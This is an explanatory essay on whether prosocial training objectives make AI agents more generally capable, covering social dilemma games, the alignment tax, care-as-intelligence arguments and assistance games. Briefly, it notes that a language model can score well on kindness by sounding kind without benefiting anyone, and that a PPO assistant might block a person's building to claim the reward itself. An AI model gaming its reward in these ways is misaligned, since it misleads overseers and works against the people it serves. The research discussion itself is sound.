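# Do prosocial objectives improve general capability in learning agents?

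## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

A prosocial objective is a training goal under which an agent scores better when others fare better, even if it gains nothing else. Artificial intelligence researchers have mostly used such objectives to get learning programs to cooperate, drawing on work by psychologists and economists who study the same motives in people. Some researchers make the much larger claim that caring about others makes an agent more intelligent in general. If so, a program trained to help others should also become better at planning a route or solving an equation than an otherwise identical program trained to benefit itself.

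Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022). They define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would best be, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek that relief. They argue that once an agent takes on the stress of others as a primary goal, the range of things it can care about has to widen, and its intelligence has to grow with it. These definitions already link care closely to intelligence, which makes the claim hard to refute. An experiment therefore needs a separate measure of intelligence. The obvious one is general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks that don't affect anyone else's welfare.

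An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and often add reinforcement learning in which a grader supplies the reward. Transfer is improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. The claim about care and intelligence is a very ambitious claim about transfer.

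### A simple case

In the game Coins, two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins appear, half of them in each player's colour. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents on this game with the following objective:

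u = r(own) · cos θ + r(others' average) · sin θ

Here u is the quantity the agent learns to maximise, r(own) is the reward the game gives it, and r(others' average) is the mean reward of everyone else. The angle θ sets how much each reward counts. At θ = 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the agent's own reward counts. At θ = 45° both are about 0.71, so the two rewards count equally. At θ = 90° only the others' average reward counts.

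For a 0° agent, taking the partner's coin is worth 1. For a 45° agent, it is worth 0.71 × (1 − 2), or −0.71, so the agent does better to leave it. The two options are equal at about 27°, where the agent's weighted gain matches its partner's weighted loss. The trained agents behaved accordingly. Selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid their partner's, and the joint score stayed around zero. Prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins on average, but they learned to avoid their partner's coins, and the joint score rose markedly.

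Psychologists call this angle social value orientation. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) credits the geometry to Griesinger and Livingston, who in 1973 treated the weights on one's own and another's payoff as a point on a circle. A later questionnaire uses 24 small decisions about dividing money to place people on that circle. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses the same cosine-and-sine formula, so it is a fairly standard way to write the objective. At 45°, the formula gives equal weight to an agent's own reward and the average of the others' rewards, so an agent in a group of five gives its own reward four times the weight of any single companion's.

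*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares the angle with two other formulas. One adds a bonus for the others' average outcome, and the other, inequity aversion, penalises an agent for being ahead of the others or behind them. Inequity aversion often produces cooperation, but it only partly fits the definition of a prosocial objective, because an agent that has fallen behind scores better when the leaders lose. The objectives used for language models fit the definition even less well. There is usually no partner whose reward the developer could average, so a grader scores the model's replies for honesty, helpfulness or kindness. A model can score well by sounding kind, whether or not anyone is better off.

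### Four claims that are easy to run together

Care, for present purposes, means being moved to act by how others fare; in a trained agent it is the part of the goals that depends on others' wellbeing. Understanding others is a different thing. Psychologists speak of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and they separate cognitive empathy (knowing what another feels) from affective empathy (being moved by it). Arguments about caring machines tend to slide between four claims:

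- Care raises intelligence: an agent that cares about others becomes more capable because of it.
- Intelligence produces care: a sufficiently capable agent will come to care about others.
- Care requires understanding: an agent cannot look after others without some grasp of their situation.
- Understanding produces care: an agent that grasps how others feel will be moved by it.

Any of these could be true without the rest. The agents that Mohamed and colleagues built illustrate this. During training, each agent can see what its peers observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns a model of its own reward and applies that model to a peer's situation to estimate how the peer is doing. The estimate then enters the agent's objective through a social term. Mohamed and colleagues call the estimating the cognitive part of empathy and the use of the estimate the motivational part. If a programmer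 sets the weight on the social term to zero, the agent can still estimate how its peers are doing, but the estimates no longer affect its objective. So if an agent with both parts becomes more capable, the gain might come from the estimating alone.

The best-known objection to linking values with ability is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. It would be strange, but not incoherent, for a superintelligent machine to have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

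If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could be indifferent to everyone, so intelligence does not guarantee care. But caring about others could still raise intelligence, because Bostrom is explicit that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, which leaves open how training produces them. People at almost any level of fitness can hold almost any job, yet some jobs make people fitter. Similarly, two agents with opposite goals might both reach a given level of ability, but one might get there sooner.

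Bostrom gives two caveats to the orthogonality thesis. An agent that can modify itself and has an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, so a goal can affect ability over time. And a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these make demands on memory, which lends some support to the idea that care requires understanding. Bostrom also discusses David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. This view counts against the claim that understanding produces care, because the belief that someone is suffering would lead to action only in an agent that already wanted to help. The orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right.

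### What would count as evidence

When an experimenter trains one agent with a prosocial objective and another without it, the most reliable result is that the first behaves more kindly in the training environment. This shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence about intelligence. In McKee, Bai and Fiske's study, different settings controlled how warm and how competent agents seemed to the people who played Coins with them. Players rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the 0° agents, and they rated agents as less competent when the experimenters had replaced half of the agents' moves with random ones.

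The main result in this literature is usually a higher group score, which a change of goal can produce without any change in skill. The games are social dilemmas, in which pursuing individual reward lowers the total. In Coins, picking up a matching coin adds 1 to the joint score, while picking up a mismatching coin subtracts 1, because the player who takes it gains 1 and the other player loses 2. Players that pick up every coin they can reach will therefore average a joint score of about zero, however good they are at reaching coins.

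The same caution applies to larger groups. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) had groups of five agents gather apples that grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked. Groups of selfish agents (0°) collected 588 points on average, groups at 45° collected 666, and groups of altruists (90°) collected 1,553. Unlike the formula above, theirs subtracts a penalty when the division of rewards departs from a target. An angle of 45° therefore means roughly "aim for equal shares", which may partly explain why the 45° groups gained so little. Among the altruists, a small part of the population got most of the reward.

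It would be stronger evidence if the prosocial agent kept its skill with partners it had never met. An agent can do well in a fixed group by settling into a role that happens to suit that group. McKee, Gemp and colleagues describe how some agents in groups that share rewards take on the communal work and keep doing it the same way, however radically the group's composition changes. They count this as a failure to learn a general policy. An agent that adjusted to strangers would have learned something about partners in general, although its skill might still be limited to interacting with other agents.

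The remaining tasks are those in which nobody needs help, such as solving a maze alone, answering a physics problem, or fixing a faulty program. A prosocial agent that beats an otherwise identical selfish agent on these tasks has gained something that the objective did not directly reward. Only these tasks test the claim in full, and such a result is the rarest in the literature. For language models, researchers usually average scores over a set of standard tests, or benchmarks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) requires those benchmarks to be separate from the material used in values training, and the same rule should apply here.

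### What a fair test needs

Even a gain on unrelated tasks could simply come from more training, which usually helps. The comparison should therefore be with a matched baseline, a model that starts from the same point and receives the same amount of compute but lacks the change under study. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports an experiment with such a baseline. One model received ordinary reinforcement learning. The other received the same amount of training, but with 5% of the material replaced by conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm.

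This still changes two things at once, since the second model's conversations and reward are both new. Keeping the conversations and changing only the reward would separate the two effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this by training a third model on the same 5% of conversations and rewarding it for generic helpfulness and for following instructions. It showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten tests of conduct and health advice, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of them. The improvement in conduct therefore seems to come from the reward. They do not report this comparison for the science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, which are the ones that bear on general capability. The model rewarded for beneficial traits also scored somewhat higher on those benchmarks.

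Experience with mathematics training suggests that swapping the reward is a worthwhile precaution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, discusses a language model whose mathematics score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Other families of model did not show the gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers an explanation: if the prompt already elicits useful behaviour from the starting model, some of the random updates will reinforce it. A developer who rewarded kindness and saw a gain of 20 points could easily credit the kindness, even though random rewards might have produced a similar gain.

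Tests of general capability also need problems that the model has not seen in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the surprising gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the test problems had appeared in the model's training data. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced marginal and unstable changes, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

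The control that experimenters most often leave out is an equally hard objective that is not prosocial. To raise the others' reward, an agent has to keep track of it, and this extra work might improve the agent's general capability whatever the motive. Setting θ = −45° in the formula for u provides such a control, because the agent then gains when it does well and the others do badly. It has to track exactly the same quantities as the agent at +45°, but with the sign of the others' reward reversed. If the agent at −45° improves on unrelated tasks as much as the one at +45°, the improvement comes from tracking the others' reward and not from trying to raise it.

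### The alignment tax

Developers use the term "alignment tax" for the general capability that a model loses when they train it to be safe or well-behaved. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A gain in capability would therefore be a negative tax, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and "sometimes negative".

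Comparing a model's scores before and after training is a poor way to measure the effect of care. A model that spends another month training on mathematics as well as good conduct will probably score higher whatever the conduct training did, so its score should be compared with a matched baseline's. Grading errors can also distort the result. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of training on human preferences, found a real loss that varied by task, but an overly strict automatic grader had first made it look like a collapse.

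Whether prosocial objectives raise or lower capability matters because AI companies compete on it. A developer has a selfish reason to build caring systems if they are more capable, but would lose ground to competitors if they are less capable. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should sometimes act for the benefit of people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. Forethought asks the leading companies to hold to this despite competitive pressure to build systems that only follow instructions. In an appendix, it raises the possibility that prosocial drives would make an AI system better at AI safety research, but calls the idea speculative and concedes that there is no strong evidence for it.

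## Why might caring about others make an agent more intelligent?

Living things stay alive by correcting errors. When a cell runs short of sugar, for example, it spends energy to get more. Doctor and colleagues build their argument on this kind of loop, which biologists call homeostasis. In their account, stress is the gap that the loop works to close, and more advanced minds run the same kind of loop with larger, more complicated goals. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it, with a little memory and a little foresight. A dog cares about more than that, but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, whereas people work towards things they won't live to see.

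They chart the largest goals an agent can pursue as a region of space and time, which they call the agent's cognitive light cone. The name comes from physics, where a light cone encloses the events that a signal sent from here and now could reach. The cognitive version measures how large a state of affairs the agent can be troubled by and work to change, not how far it can see or travel. They use it to compare bacteria, animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence.

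If an agent starts to treat other agents' stress as its own problem, its goals cover more places and longer periods. Its light cone is therefore larger, and on this scale a larger cone means a more intelligent agent. Doctor and colleagues write that this happens "necessarily". They also think the change is mechanically easy, because an agent already has sensors that measure its own condition and only has to point some of them outwards. The process can then reinforce itself, because a more intelligent agent is better at noticing that something else is an agent with troubles of its own. That gives it more to care about, and dealing with those troubles takes more intelligence.

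Their best example comes from the cells of the body. Neighbouring cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from inside one cell to inside the next. If an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the surge spreads to its neighbour, and nothing in the signal shows which cell was injured. A cell that harms its neighbour therefore suffers the effects itself within seconds. On this account the cells are still selfish, but the self they serve now includes the cells they are joined to. This larger self can also pursue larger goals. A single cell tries to become two cells, while a joined group can build an organ, or a hand with the right number of fingers.

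The example is good, but a gap junction changes two things at once. It gives a cell both a stake in its neighbour's fate and access to its neighbour's information. The information might account for all of the extra problem-solving.

### The Bodhisattva vow

In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a Bodhisattva vows to attain awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, everywhere and for all time. Awakening includes omniscience, since helping everyone requires knowing what everyone needs. Doctor and colleagues treat the vow as a design principle for AI. An engineer would normally give a system a series of goals, each larger than the last. Under this principle, the system would instead have the goal of enlarging its own goals to address the needs of others. In their comparison with machine learning, stress corresponds to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. An artificial Bodhisattva would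 need a protocol through which other agents' stress signals could drive its behaviour.

"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" describes each agent using two light cones. The physical light cone contains the states the agent could reach, and the care light cone contains the states it cares about. A chess player who has lost the queen and both rooks might still be aiming for a checkmate that needs a queen or rooks, and that position lies inside the care cone but outside the physical one. When a person takes the Bodhisattva vow to help all sentient beings, their care cone becomes infinite at once, while their physical cone stays the same size as any other human's. The paper acknowledges that a new Bodhisattva will probably notice no difference and will go on thinking much as before. It still endorses the Buddhist tradition's description of this first commitment as "the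 root of omniscience", because in its framework "care translates into intelligence".

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a more recent account of the light cone, makes a slightly more cautious claim. It links a wider cone, as a first approximation, to a greater ability to solve hard problems flexibly. But it also includes memory, prediction and problem-solving capacity in the definition of the cone, so a wider cone means more ability by definition, and caring about more things is no longer enough to widen it.

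### Mortal agents

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, reach a similar conclusion without defining intelligence in terms of care. They start by observing that simulated agents are rarely in real danger. If a simulated robot falls off a cliff, the program resets and the robot tries again. A living body can't be reset, and its eyes, limbs and brain are parts of the world that can break. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can enter a terminal state, meaning one it can never leave.

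A mortal agent that wants to survive has good reason to keep its options open. The usual measure of this is empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent could bring about within a given number of steps. An agent that could reach any of eight squares has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because every action has the same result.

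To keep this number high for a long time in a changing world, an agent has to learn what causes what, including what would damage its own sensors and limbs, because it can't rely on habits that suit one situation. Causal knowledge of that kind carries over to new situations, so Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortality would help an agent generalise, or perform well in circumstances unlike those of its training.

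They derive care for others from the same drive. If four of the eight squares an agent can reach lie behind a door that only its partner can open, the partner's death would reduce the agent's empowerment from 3 bits to 2, so the agent has a reason to keep its partner alive. They also argue that an agent that is part of the world has no fixed boundary with its surroundings, and may come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself. They admit that agents can sometimes gain options by taking them away from others, but expect this to backfire often where losses are permanent and agents depend on one another.

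If this argument is right, mortality produces both generalisation and care, and care need not be what produces the generalisation. A hermit on a dangerous mountain has good reason to learn how the mountain works, even with nobody else to look after. An engineer who accepted the argument would therefore have a reason to make agents mortal, but not yet a reason to think that caring agents are more capable than equally mortal agents that care about nobody.

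The care is also conditional, at least at first. A partner who can't open any doors adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, so the agent has no reason to save it. A prosocial objective would reward the agent for saving the partner anyway. An extended self might close this gap, but an experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite suggests that this doesn't happen by itself. Agents that could see a partner's condition did not help until that condition became part of their own drive.

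### Large goals without care

The argument from the light cone is bolder, and it depends mostly on a definition. If an agent's intelligence is measured by the size of its goals, then adopting larger goals makes it more intelligent, whether or not it gets better at achieving them. Doctor and colleagues also describe intelligence as competence at reaching a goal despite disturbances, and they expect an intelligent system to find simpler solutions than an unintelligent one. Having a larger goal guarantees neither competence nor simpler solutions, so "necessarily" is justified only under the first definition.

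Even on that definition, an agent could have an enormous goal and care about nobody. Bostrom's machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach has a fairly small goal, but the goal would be gigantic if the machine had to count every grain on every planet. Doctor and colleagues anticipate this problem and compare the Bodhisattva's vow with some alternatives.

A vow to know everything throughout time and space is a possible alternative to caring about others as a driver of intelligence. Proponents of care reply that an agent's light cone covers what it tries to modify as well as what it measures, and that a pure desire for knowledge includes no drive to modify anything. They suspect that such a desire would lead to passivity. This seems doubtful, because science modifies the world a great deal. For example, finding out what is inside an atom requires building a machine to smash it.

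Another vow is to subjugate everyone for one's own pleasure. They answer that personal wants are limited and rather predictable (most people want pleasure, wealth and health), whereas the Bodhisattva has to discover and meet the needs of endlessly many different beings. This is a better reply, but it relies on an unstated switch from the size of the goals to their variety, since both vows cover the same stretch of space and time. Simple goals can also require many different means. A swindler who wants to take money from everyone on Earth has to find out what each person hopes for and fears.

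The most difficult rival is Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who wants nothing for himself and works to prevent every being from awakening. Doctor and colleagues concede that his light cone seems larger than that of an ordinary selfish agent. They answer that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which should take less measuring and modifying than the endless transformation the Bodhisattva seeks. But beings trying to awaken will keep finding new ways to do it, and Māra has to anticipate them all. Like the agent at θ = −45°, he has to track how others are doing as closely as someone who wanted to help them would.

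### Two rooms and one boiler

Caring about more things is different from being able to do more about them. In the chess example, Doctor and colleagues end the player's care cone where the player can no longer read ahead, so only a perfect player's cone would cover every position. That cone grows with skill. The cone in the vow grows with commitment, and vowing to find the best move in every position does not by itself make a beginner more skilled.

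They would probably answer that the ability comes later. They argue that people can't choose their next thought but can take up practices that gradually change the kinds of thoughts they have. The commitment leads to harder problems, which lead to more intelligence, although they acknowledge that this cycle can break down. This is a claim about learning, and a very simple machine is enough to test its logic.

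A thermostat measures the temperature of one room and heats it until it reaches, say, 20°C. To make the thermostat care about the room next door, in the thin sense that Doctor and colleagues use for simple systems, an engineer adds one more term to the error that it tries to reduce:

E = (20 − T₁)² + (20 − T₂)²

Here T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the two rooms. If each room has its own heater and there is plenty of heat, the thermostat's goals can cover twice the space without it learning anything new. It can apply its old rule in each room, turning the heater on when the room is too cold.

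Suppose instead that the rooms share one boiler, which can supply 12 units of heat. It is 10°C outside. Each unit warms the first room by 1°C but the second by only 0.5°C, because the second room leaks. A selfish controller gives the first room the 10 units it needs and ignores the second. A caring controller can't bring both rooms to their target temperatures. It does best by giving 6.4 units to the first and 5.6 to the second, which leaves them at 16.4°C and 12.8°C. To find that split, it has to learn how badly each room leaks, so caring demands more of the controller in this case.

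A selfish controller can face the same problem, though. Suppose it has 12 units of heat to last a single room a day and a night, and somebody leaves a window open after dark, so each unit does only half as much good at night. If no heat carries over from day to night, the best split is again 6.4 and 5.6. This controller has to learn exactly as much as the caring one, even though it heats only its own room. The shortage of heat and the uneven leakage made the task harder. Neither controller has learned anything that would help it with tasks other than heating.

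The best argument that caring about others makes an agent more intelligent is that it gives the agent more hard problems to solve. An agent that chooses its own problems would soon meet its own needs, so it might keep learning for longer if it also cared about others. But curiosity or rivalry could have the same effect. And developers choose the problems for the AI systems they train, so they can give endless difficult mathematics to a system that cares about nobody. Harder objectives don't always help learning either. In Coins, the prosocial agents learned more slowly than the selfish ones.

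### What supporters have tested

Doctor and colleagues offer no experiment. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose simulations to test their argument and cite existing results that fit parts of it. Agents that used their internal bodily states to decide which policy to follow did better than standard agents, and their advantage grew in more complex environments. This is evidence about capability, but it doesn't test caring about others, because the bodily states were the agents' own. Another simulation provides evidence about conduct. In it, an agent shared its world with a pet and tried to keep its own possible future paths as varied as it could. When the agent also represented the pet's states, it gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move around more.

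*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (Laukkonen et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to put "care" into a language model. Laukkonen and colleagues adopt the argument about light cones and extend it to claim that "scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous". But they also describe two failures, and if either can happen, compassion and intelligence are not synonymous. In "cold wisdom", a person or system has the insight but doesn't act with compassion, and in "dumb compassion" it is driven to help but doesn't understand the causes of the distress.

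They also write down an objective in which the distress of others counts as the agent's own prediction error, with a weight that increases how much it counts. But they didn't train a model on it. Their pilot experiment used prompts, which leave the model unchanged. They took 100 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called AILuminate and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without added instructions. The "boundless care" instructions told the model to make relieving suffering its main criterion. GPT-4o then graded the answers out of 100.

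| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness (hold beliefs and goals lightly) | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation (reflect on biases and limits of knowledge) | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness (monitor one's own reasoning) | 69.4 |
| Non-duality (self and others are not separate) | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| Care combined with the other principles | 74.7 |

All of the improvements except the one for emptiness were statistically significant. But the grades measured how safe and humane the answers were. Harmfulness counted for 20% of the score, and clear refusal and avoidance of bias for 15% each. Another 15% went to "empathetic tone", which the grader judged by signs of genuine care, and the rest to depth of wisdom, constructive guidance and admitting uncertainty. A model told to be compassionate will naturally do well on a test of compassionate tone. In one example, a student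 who hasn't studied for a test asks for help cheating. Without instructions, the model refuses in one sentence. With the care instructions, it also refuses, but sympathises and suggests ways to use the remaining time. The second answer is probably more useful to the student, but writing it requires no more problem-solving ability.

The prior relaxation prompt mentions neither compassion nor suffering, yet it produced about three-quarters of the gain that boundless care did. This also makes it harder to credit care for the improvement, much of which may come from making the model stop and think about a harmful request. A neutral prompt of the same length, asking for careful thought about something else, would have helped to settle this.

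*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* also reports much more cooperation and a higher joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma in which each of two players does better by betraying the other. As in Coins, the higher joint reward could come from a change of goal without any change in skill.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader research programme for AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its contributors include people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the biologist Michael Levin, who co-wrote the light cone argument. The proposed tests cover moral reasoning, humility about what the model knows, cooperation between agents, and whether users gain autonomy and skill. According to the paper, developers usually work on capability first, with its own benchmarks, and then on alignment,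 with separate measures. Developers who work in this order would find out that training in good values had made a model more capable only if they reran the capability benchmarks afterwards.

In one project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for a language model. The developers then fine-tuned a model on these principles. It was less biased and performed equally well on benchmarks, so the alignment tax was about zero.

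## Must an agent understand others in order to care for them?

A less ambitious argument than the one about light cones is that care makes an agent more intelligent by forcing it to understand other minds. The argument has four steps:

1. Helping people means bringing about what is good for them.
2. What is good for people depends on what they believe, want and feel.
3. An agent that scores better when others fare better will therefore score higher if it learns to work out their beliefs, wants and feelings.
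4. That ability is useful for much else, so the agent becomes more capable in general.

Step 2 has exceptions, since anyone can see what would be good for a drowning man without knowing his opinions. Step 3 is more doubtful. A helper may have an easier way to score well than understanding people, and it may never learn to understand them even if that would raise its score.

### Two doors

Suppose a person needs to get through one of two locked doors. The right door is worth 10 to them and the wrong one is worth nothing. A helper can unlock doors but doesn't know which one is right, and considers them equally likely. The helper's score is the person's gain minus any extra penalty for helping.

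If the helper guesses which of the two doors the person wants, it scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If it opens both, it takes a penalty of 3 and always scores 10 − 3 = 7. It could also watch the person for clues and open the door they seem to want. If the clues indicate the right door with probability q, this scores 10q on average, which is better than opening both doors only when q is above 0.7.

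A helper whose clues are right 65% of the time understands something about the person, but does better by ignoring it. This is a problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. Once it has learned to open both doors, it gets no reward for improving its reading of the person from 50% to 60% accuracy, because acting on that reading still scores less than 7.

With ten doors and a penalty of 3 for each door opened after the first, opening them all would incur a penalty of 27 to gain 10. A blind guess earns 1 on average, so any clue better than chance is worth using. Understanding what people want therefore helps when they might want many different things and covering every possibility carries a large penalty.

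### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of problem into a general model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; w)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and w describes what the human wants. The human knows w, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible w and has to improve these estimates by watching what the human does.

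The robot's objective is purely prosocial because its reward is the human's reward. A robot that copied people's desires after watching them in the morning would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game tries to get coffee for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody has to program the robot to learn about the human, because the shared reward already gives it a reason to. They also prove that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its beliefs about w.

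Their main example resembles the two doors. A paperclip is worth w to the human and a staple is worth 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If it knows nothing about w, 90 of one kind are worth 45 on average, so it should make 50 of each, which are always worth 50 in total. But if the human first makes two staples, and the robot concludes that w is below a third and one sixth on average, it should make 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average.

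The human also has a reason to teach. If w is 0.49, staples are very slightly better, and the human's most valuable option is to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as a simple preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on its own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

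Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games. In the larger games they could then solve, the human taught the robot, and the robot did better for the human by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on later theory in which the best joint play requires the human to choose actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot to interpret them as chosen for that purpose. This takes fairly sophisticated understanding, since the robot has to consider what the human is trying to tell it.

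A saboteur would also benefit from understanding the human. If a robot whose goal was to make the human do badly knew nothing about w, it would make 90 items of one kind, worth 45 points on average. If it learned that w was about one sixth, it would make 90 paperclips, worth only 15. The information is therefore worth 30 points to the saboteur, compared with 25 to the helper. The helper's advantage is that people have a reason to keep teaching it, whereas they would try to mislead a saboteur once they noticed what it was doing.

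### Building someone else's house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

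Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing when it couldn't and had only the shared reward to learn from. Placing a block increases the expected reward only if the placement is more than 50% likely to be correct, and an untrained assistant is usually wrong. So the assistant first learned to leave the blocks alone, and it never learned what the person wanted.

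The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates understanding from acting. One part of its neural network predicts which block the blueprint has at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. During training, the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The results below come from 1,000 games with a simulated person, using houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

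| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, shared reward only | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO had a reward that depended only on its own blocks, with an extra training signal for placing them correctly, so its objective was no longer purely prosocial. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

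Results from AssistanceZero support the claim that good help requires understanding. The system used its memory of what the person had done earlier to learn from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. Without that memory, its net contribution to the house fell from about 25% to slightly below zero.

But Laidlaw and colleagues trained the goal predictor directly on the true blueprints, so the helping reward did not produce this understanding by itself. The assistant also needed a way to plan with its predictions. When they added only a goal prediction task to the best version of PPO, its share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%.

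The assistant also needed realistic simulated people to train with. Assistants trained with simulated people who built houses almost perfectly did worst when faced with realistic behaviour. The best training partners combined some planning with imitation of five real players recorded over 18 games. An assistant trained with such a partner then helped 16 human participants, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They rated an expert human assistant at 4.0 and a model trained to imitate the expert's moves at 1.7.

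### Helping without knowing the goal

People who don't know a friend's tastes often give money, which is useful for almost any goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained agents to help on the same principle. Their helper tries to maximise

Σₜ γᵗ · C(sₜ)

where C(sₜ) is the amount of choice that another agent, the leader, has at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later choice count for less. The simplest measure of choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. Another is the entropy of the leader's future state, which also takes account of how likely each state is. The cheapest looks one step ahead and measures how evenly the leader spreads its probabilities over its next actions. None of them mentions the leader's goal.

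In one small grid, the leader wants an apple behind a door, and only the helper can operate the switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future (a high enough discount factor, γ) held the door open. In another grid, the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper with a short horizon and a high γ blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few options. This kept the leader free to move elsewhere but stopped it from reaching the apple.

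The method did well in larger tests. In a foraging game where two agents have to approach an apple from different sides, the helper eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader's amount of choice gives the helper feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mostly when a pursuer catches the leader. In a game about distributing three kinds of resource, recipients failed to get something they wanted 7.1% to 8.2% of the time with this method, compared with 8.1% for a helper trained on their preferences and 33.6% for random sharing.

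In the foraging and tag tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues still trained the helper using exact information about how the leader would behave, though not why, because they calculated the helper's reward from the leader's own policy. Their one-step measure of choice can also be misleading, because a leader whose actions are all equally hopeless would choose at random and so appear to have plenty of choice.

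Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a version of empowerment. Their assistant maximises the human's empowerment instead of its own:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the human's action, s⁺ is a later state of the world, and E is the average over everything that might happen. I is mutual information, which measures how much information the action gives about the later state. If a person is equally likely to take either of two paths that lead to different rooms, the choice gives 1 bit of information about where they end up. If a fallen tree forces both paths to the same room, the choice gives no information, so the assistant has a reason to move the tree.

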